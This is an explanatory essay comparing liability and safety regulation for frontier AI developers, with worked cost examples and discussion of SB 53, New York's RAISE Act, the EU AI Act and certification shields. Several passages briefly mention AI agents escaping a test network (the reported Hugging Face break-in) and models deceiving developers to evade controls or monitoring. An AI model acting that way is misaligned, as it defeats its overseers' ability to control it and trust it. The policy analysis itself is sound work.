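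Developers know the most about their own models, which favours liability. A firm that expects to pay for harm has reason to act on everything it knows, including risks an inspector might not think to ask about. Weil wants liability to play the leading role partly because government agencies are "poorly positioned" to understand advanced AI compared with the companies that train it. But governments know some things that developers don't, such as which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and they can compare incident reports from companies that keep secrets from each other. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) shows that if a government knows of a danger that firms underestimate, a safety standard can correct for their error.

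The table applies the test to two very different businesses.

| Question | A shop whose AI agent orders the wrong stock | A developer whose model could cause a $1 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The shop and its supplier (favours liability) | Mostly the developer (favours liability) |
| Could it pay for the harm? | Usually (favours liability) | No (favours regulation) |
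| Would victims sue and win? | Often, if they lost enough money (favours liability) | Perhaps not, if the cause is hard to prove (favours regulation) |
| What would regulation cost? | A lot, because there are so many shops (favours liability) | Fairly little, because there are so few developers (favours regulation) |

Liability costs little to administer until someone is harmed, whereas regulation requires paying inspectors every year. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that only a few firms build frontier systems, the most advanced ones, so a government could oversee them without expanding enormously.

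Shavell's test gives a clear answer for the shop but not for the developer. For a disaster that large, the developer's inability to pay probably matters more than its better knowledge, because knowing how to prevent harm helps little if the developer has too little reason to do so.

### Kovac's remedies

Kovac concludes that the debate over controlling hazards like AI "boils down to a question of efficient ex ante safety regulation", meaning regulation that applies before harm occurs. His remedies include minimum-asset rules, registration, safety standards, criminal liability, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

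A minimum-asset rule would bar a firm from running a dangerous system unless it had enough assets to pay for the harm the system could cause. In the hypothetical $1 trillion disaster, a developer needs about $368 billion for a negligence rule to give it an incentive to take full care. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has that much in liquid funds, so a minimum at that level might shut both down. A $1 billion minimum would exclude only smaller firms and leave the large developers' incentives unchanged.

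The rule can also stop work that is worth doing. In the example, a developer with $40 billion spends nothing on care, and its system does $20 billion of harm on average. If the system is worth $30 billion to society before counting that harm, banning it loses $10 billion. A safety standard that made the developer spend $3.0 billion on care would leave society $26 billion better off than a ban would.

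Registration would require developers to tell the government which systems they run and who is responsible for each. This would help victims find someone to sue and help inspectors know where to go, though it would not make the systems safer by itself. It works best when the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once people can download a model, the register might still list its developer, but not someone using a copy to commit fraud.

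A safety standard can require a result, such as an agent failing to escape from a test network, or a method, such as two separate barriers around that network. A rule about results lets developers find the cheapest way to comply, but the regulator needs a reliable test. A rule about methods is easier to check but goes out of date faster. Weil objects that nobody knows how to make AI safe at every level of capability, so no list of rules could ensure safety without banning models above a certain level. A regulator could instead make developers prove that a system is safe before they run it, but if nobody can prove it, this would have the same effect as a ban.

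Managers could face criminal liability for breaking safety rules before any disaster happened. It is easier to prove that a manager knowingly ran an unregistered system or faked a test result than to prove guilt for a disaster that nobody intended. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, notes that if courts could tell whether a firm had taken the right amount of care, a harsh enough non-monetary penalty would make even a poor firm take it. For AI, the right amount of care is hard to know.

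### Using both

A regulator that can't tell which firms are the most dangerous has to set one standard for all of them. In Shavell's model, the best single standard suits a firm of average danger, so it is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the riskier ones. Adding liability can improve on this because a dangerous firm that expects to pay for its accidents will take more precautions than the standard requires. The regulator can then lower the standard, which saves the safer firms money.

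Shavell concluded that using both regulation and liability is generally best, unless firms have so few assets, or so little chance of being sued, that liability adds nothing. Schmitz found that this result depended on courts setting damages too low. If courts raise damages to make up for the injurers who escape suit, and all firms are equally rich, then either regulation or liability alone is best. But if some firms are rich and others poor, using both can be better, because a safety standard controls the poor firms while liability makes the rich and dangerous ones do more than the standard requires.

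A numerical example illustrates Schmitz's argument. Suppose half of all developers could cause a $100 billion disaster and the other half a $1,000 billion disaster. Within each group, half can pay for all the harm and half have only $40 billion. The care curve is the same as in the earlier example, and liability is strict.

| Rules | Average cost per developer, including harm to victims |
|---|---|
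| Liability only | $6.92bn |
| A standard requiring $2.4bn of care, without liability | $3.40bn |
| The same standard with liability | $3.34bn |
| A standard requiring $2.1bn of care, with liability | $3.31bn |
| A standard requiring $2.1bn of care that excuses firms from liability | $3.45bn |

Most of the improvement comes from making poorer developers take some care. Adding liability to the standard saves less than 3%, and only because some developers can pay for a $1,000 billion disaster. If none had more than $100 billion, liability would lead them to spend at most $0.69 billion on care, which is less than the standard already requires. The case for using both is therefore much stronger for disasters that at least some developers can pay for.

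The last row shows why complying with a standard should not excuse a firm from liability. If it did, the richest and most dangerous developers would spend only $2.1 billion on care instead of $3.0 billion, and the average cost would be higher than under regulation alone. American negligence law generally treats compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care but not as a complete defence.

Schmitz also considers requiring poor firms to meet a safety standard while rich firms face only liability, though he warns that this might violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. California does nearly the opposite and gives its richest AI developers the most duties. This makes sense if the richest developers also build the most dangerous systems, a possibility Schmitz's model leaves out, and if even they couldn't pay for the worst disasters.

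### What the law requires before anything goes wrong

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest duties. The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses in the EU. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's definition of systemic risk doesn't set a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

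California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the state's legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. The text of the new law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities. Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer of that size must:

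- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

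The law lets each developer write its own plan and doesn't require the state to approve it, so a developer could publish a weak plan and follow it fully.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping its developer's or user's control; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

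This definition fits rogue agents and weapons much better than economic failures. A faulty update that made thousands of companies' agents approve bad invoices, or trading agents that all sold at once, could easily cost $1 billion but might involve no weapon, crime or loss of control. An incident without injuries or catastrophic harm counts as a critical safety incident only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and materially increases catastrophic risk. Even the break-in at Hugging Face might not have been a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and it happened during a test of the models' hacking ability.

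When the governor signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) reports that developers had to start registering in November. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes an earlier version of the bill as narrower than California's law, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

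Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The table compares the maximum fines with the losses they are meant to prevent. The EU caps fines for these models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the table assumes a developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion.

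| Law | Maximum fine | Share of a $1bn loss | Share of a $1tn loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.2bn | 120% | 0.12% |
| California's SB 53 | $1m per violation | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| New York's RAISE Act, after a first violation | $3m per violation | 0.3% | 0.0003% |

A regulator can impose a fine without waiting for a disaster, so the fine only has to exceed what a developer saves by taking too little care, even if that is less than the harm. In the invented example, a developer with $100 billion expects to spend a total of $1.69 billion on care and losses in court. Spending the ideal $3.0 billion on care would raise that total to $3.1 billion, so a fine would have to exceed $1.4 billion to change its decision, or $14 billion if inspectors caught only one offender in ten. The EU's fine comes close to $1.4 billion. California's is about 1,400 times too small, so SB 53 probably depends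 more on publicity and on companies' reluctance to break the law.

### Shields for developers who meet a standard

Some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they meet a safety standard. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* gives an economic argument for this. Courts make mistakes, and the fear of an unfair judgment can deter firms from activities that would benefit society. If a government sets clear standards in advance, the best policy may be to let compliance block lawsuits completely in some situations and only reduce the penalties in others.

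Ball applies a similar idea to AI. The government would authorise several private organisations to certify developers that chose to take part. A certified developer would have to meet a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires, and in return victims couldn't sue it when a customer misused its model. The organisations could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and be vulnerable to political pressure.

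He would certify the whole company, including its internal models and research practices, because developers now update models almost weekly. The protection would cover misuse by customers, such as a criminal using a chatbot to plan fraud. It doesn't seem designed for cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where the developer's own agents escaped from a test.

The shield could make a developer with limited assets safer. Suppose all the danger in the invented example came from misuse. The developer with $100 billion would accept any standard that cost less than the $1.69 billion it already expects to spend and lose. A standard costing just under that amount would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to about 0.37%. But a developer that could pay for the whole disaster already spends $3.0 billion on care. If a lenient certifier required only $1 billion, the shield would let that developer spend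 less, raising the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.74%.

Much therefore depends on how strict the certifiers are. They would have a reason to be lenient if developers chose and paid them, as Weil has warned about safety verifiers. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, and the government would oversee their work. But officials would then have to understand AI well enough to recognise a bad certificate, which is part of the problem he wanted to avoid. Victims would also lose their right to sue a certified developer over misuse, even if the certifier had been careless.

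California's governor approved SB 813, a law on independent assessments of AI safety risks, on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes it in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* as the first such framework in the nation. CIO Dive reports that the law sets out how outside organisations can check whether AI systems comply with state law, and that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

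The bill changed considerably. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a version that might have protected the developers of certified models in civil lawsuits. By January 2026, the draft would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the non-profit Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom also helped fund CSIS's report on AI insurance, and Ball was a Fathom fellow when he published his proposal. The idea therefore has fewer independent supporters than it first appears to, though that doesn't make it wrong.

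### The case against regulating early

Early rules can be wrong because regulators have to write them before they know much. Ball's example is rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers then found that extra training in reasoning could make a model far more capable, and many existing thresholds would have missed such models. SB 53 also counts the computing power used in later training, and from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. This should help, although the legislature would still have to act on the advice.

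Weil adds that regulation is good at making firms adopt proven precautions but bad at making them invent new ones. Once a developer has met every rule, regulation gives it no further reason to look for better safeguards, whereas liability does if the developer expects to pay for accidents. This objection is strong for AI, where many of the necessary safeguards don't exist yet. It is weaker for disasters that no developer could pay for, because liability also gives developers too little reason to invent safeguards against those.

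Regulators can also end up serving the industry they oversee, which economists call capture. Large developers may welcome expensive rules that smaller rivals can't afford, or weak ones that change nothing. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it noted that the major developers had already begun publishing safety plans voluntarily. The law may be sensible because it makes other developers catch up, but it requires little of the major ones that they weren't already doing.

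Delay can also do harm. Weil notes that nuclear power has proved much safer than coal or gas, but that American regulation has almost entirely stifled its growth since 1974. Regulators could make a similar mistake with AI. If an AI medical system would save 8,000 people a year, delaying it by six months would lead to 4,000 deaths. The delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a disaster that killed 8 million people by more than 0.05 percentage points, but a regulator would rarely know whether it had done so.

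Much of the case against early regulation applies only to strict rules. Requiring developers to report incidents costs them fairly little and helps the government learn what stricter rules should require. Starting in 2027, California must publish an annual anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which could also help insurers and courts.

### Risks created in other countries

Strict rules might drive developers abroad. Suppose a country's own developers and foreign ones each pose a 1% chance of a worldwide disaster, about 2% in total. A new law drives half of the domestic work to a country where it is twice as dangerous as before, and halves the risk from the work that stays. The total risk rises to about 2.25%, so the law makes everyone less safe.

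Governments can reduce this problem by applying their rules to whoever sells in their market. The EU's AI Act covers developers that offer their models in the EU, wherever they are based, and few large developers would want to give up European customers. But a military laboratory or a company with enough customers elsewhere can ignore the threat of losing that market.

Weil acknowledges that liability has the same weakness. He suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce judgments from each other's courts, but he doubts it is practical. Neither private lawsuits nor most safety rules would work well if a government took over its country's AI developers. SB 53 already excludes risks from the lawful activities of the US federal government.

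National law can do more to stop domestic developers from adding to the danger abroad. Companies may be unable to protect their models from another state's hackers, so Weil would combine security rules with direct government help. He also worries that if an American company released a model anyone can download, Chinese developers might learn enough from it to catch up, and an American rival might then rush out an unsafe system. No court would hold the first company liable for any resulting disaster, so Weil thinks such releases may need some direct regulation.

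A country can also prepare for accidents it can't prevent by requiring hospitals and power companies to keep backups and fix security flaws quickly. This would limit the damage from a foreign AI agent as well as a domestic one, but it would do little against a system capable of killing everyone. To reduce that risk, the governments with the most advanced developers would have to agree on limits and find a way to check that the others were keeping them.
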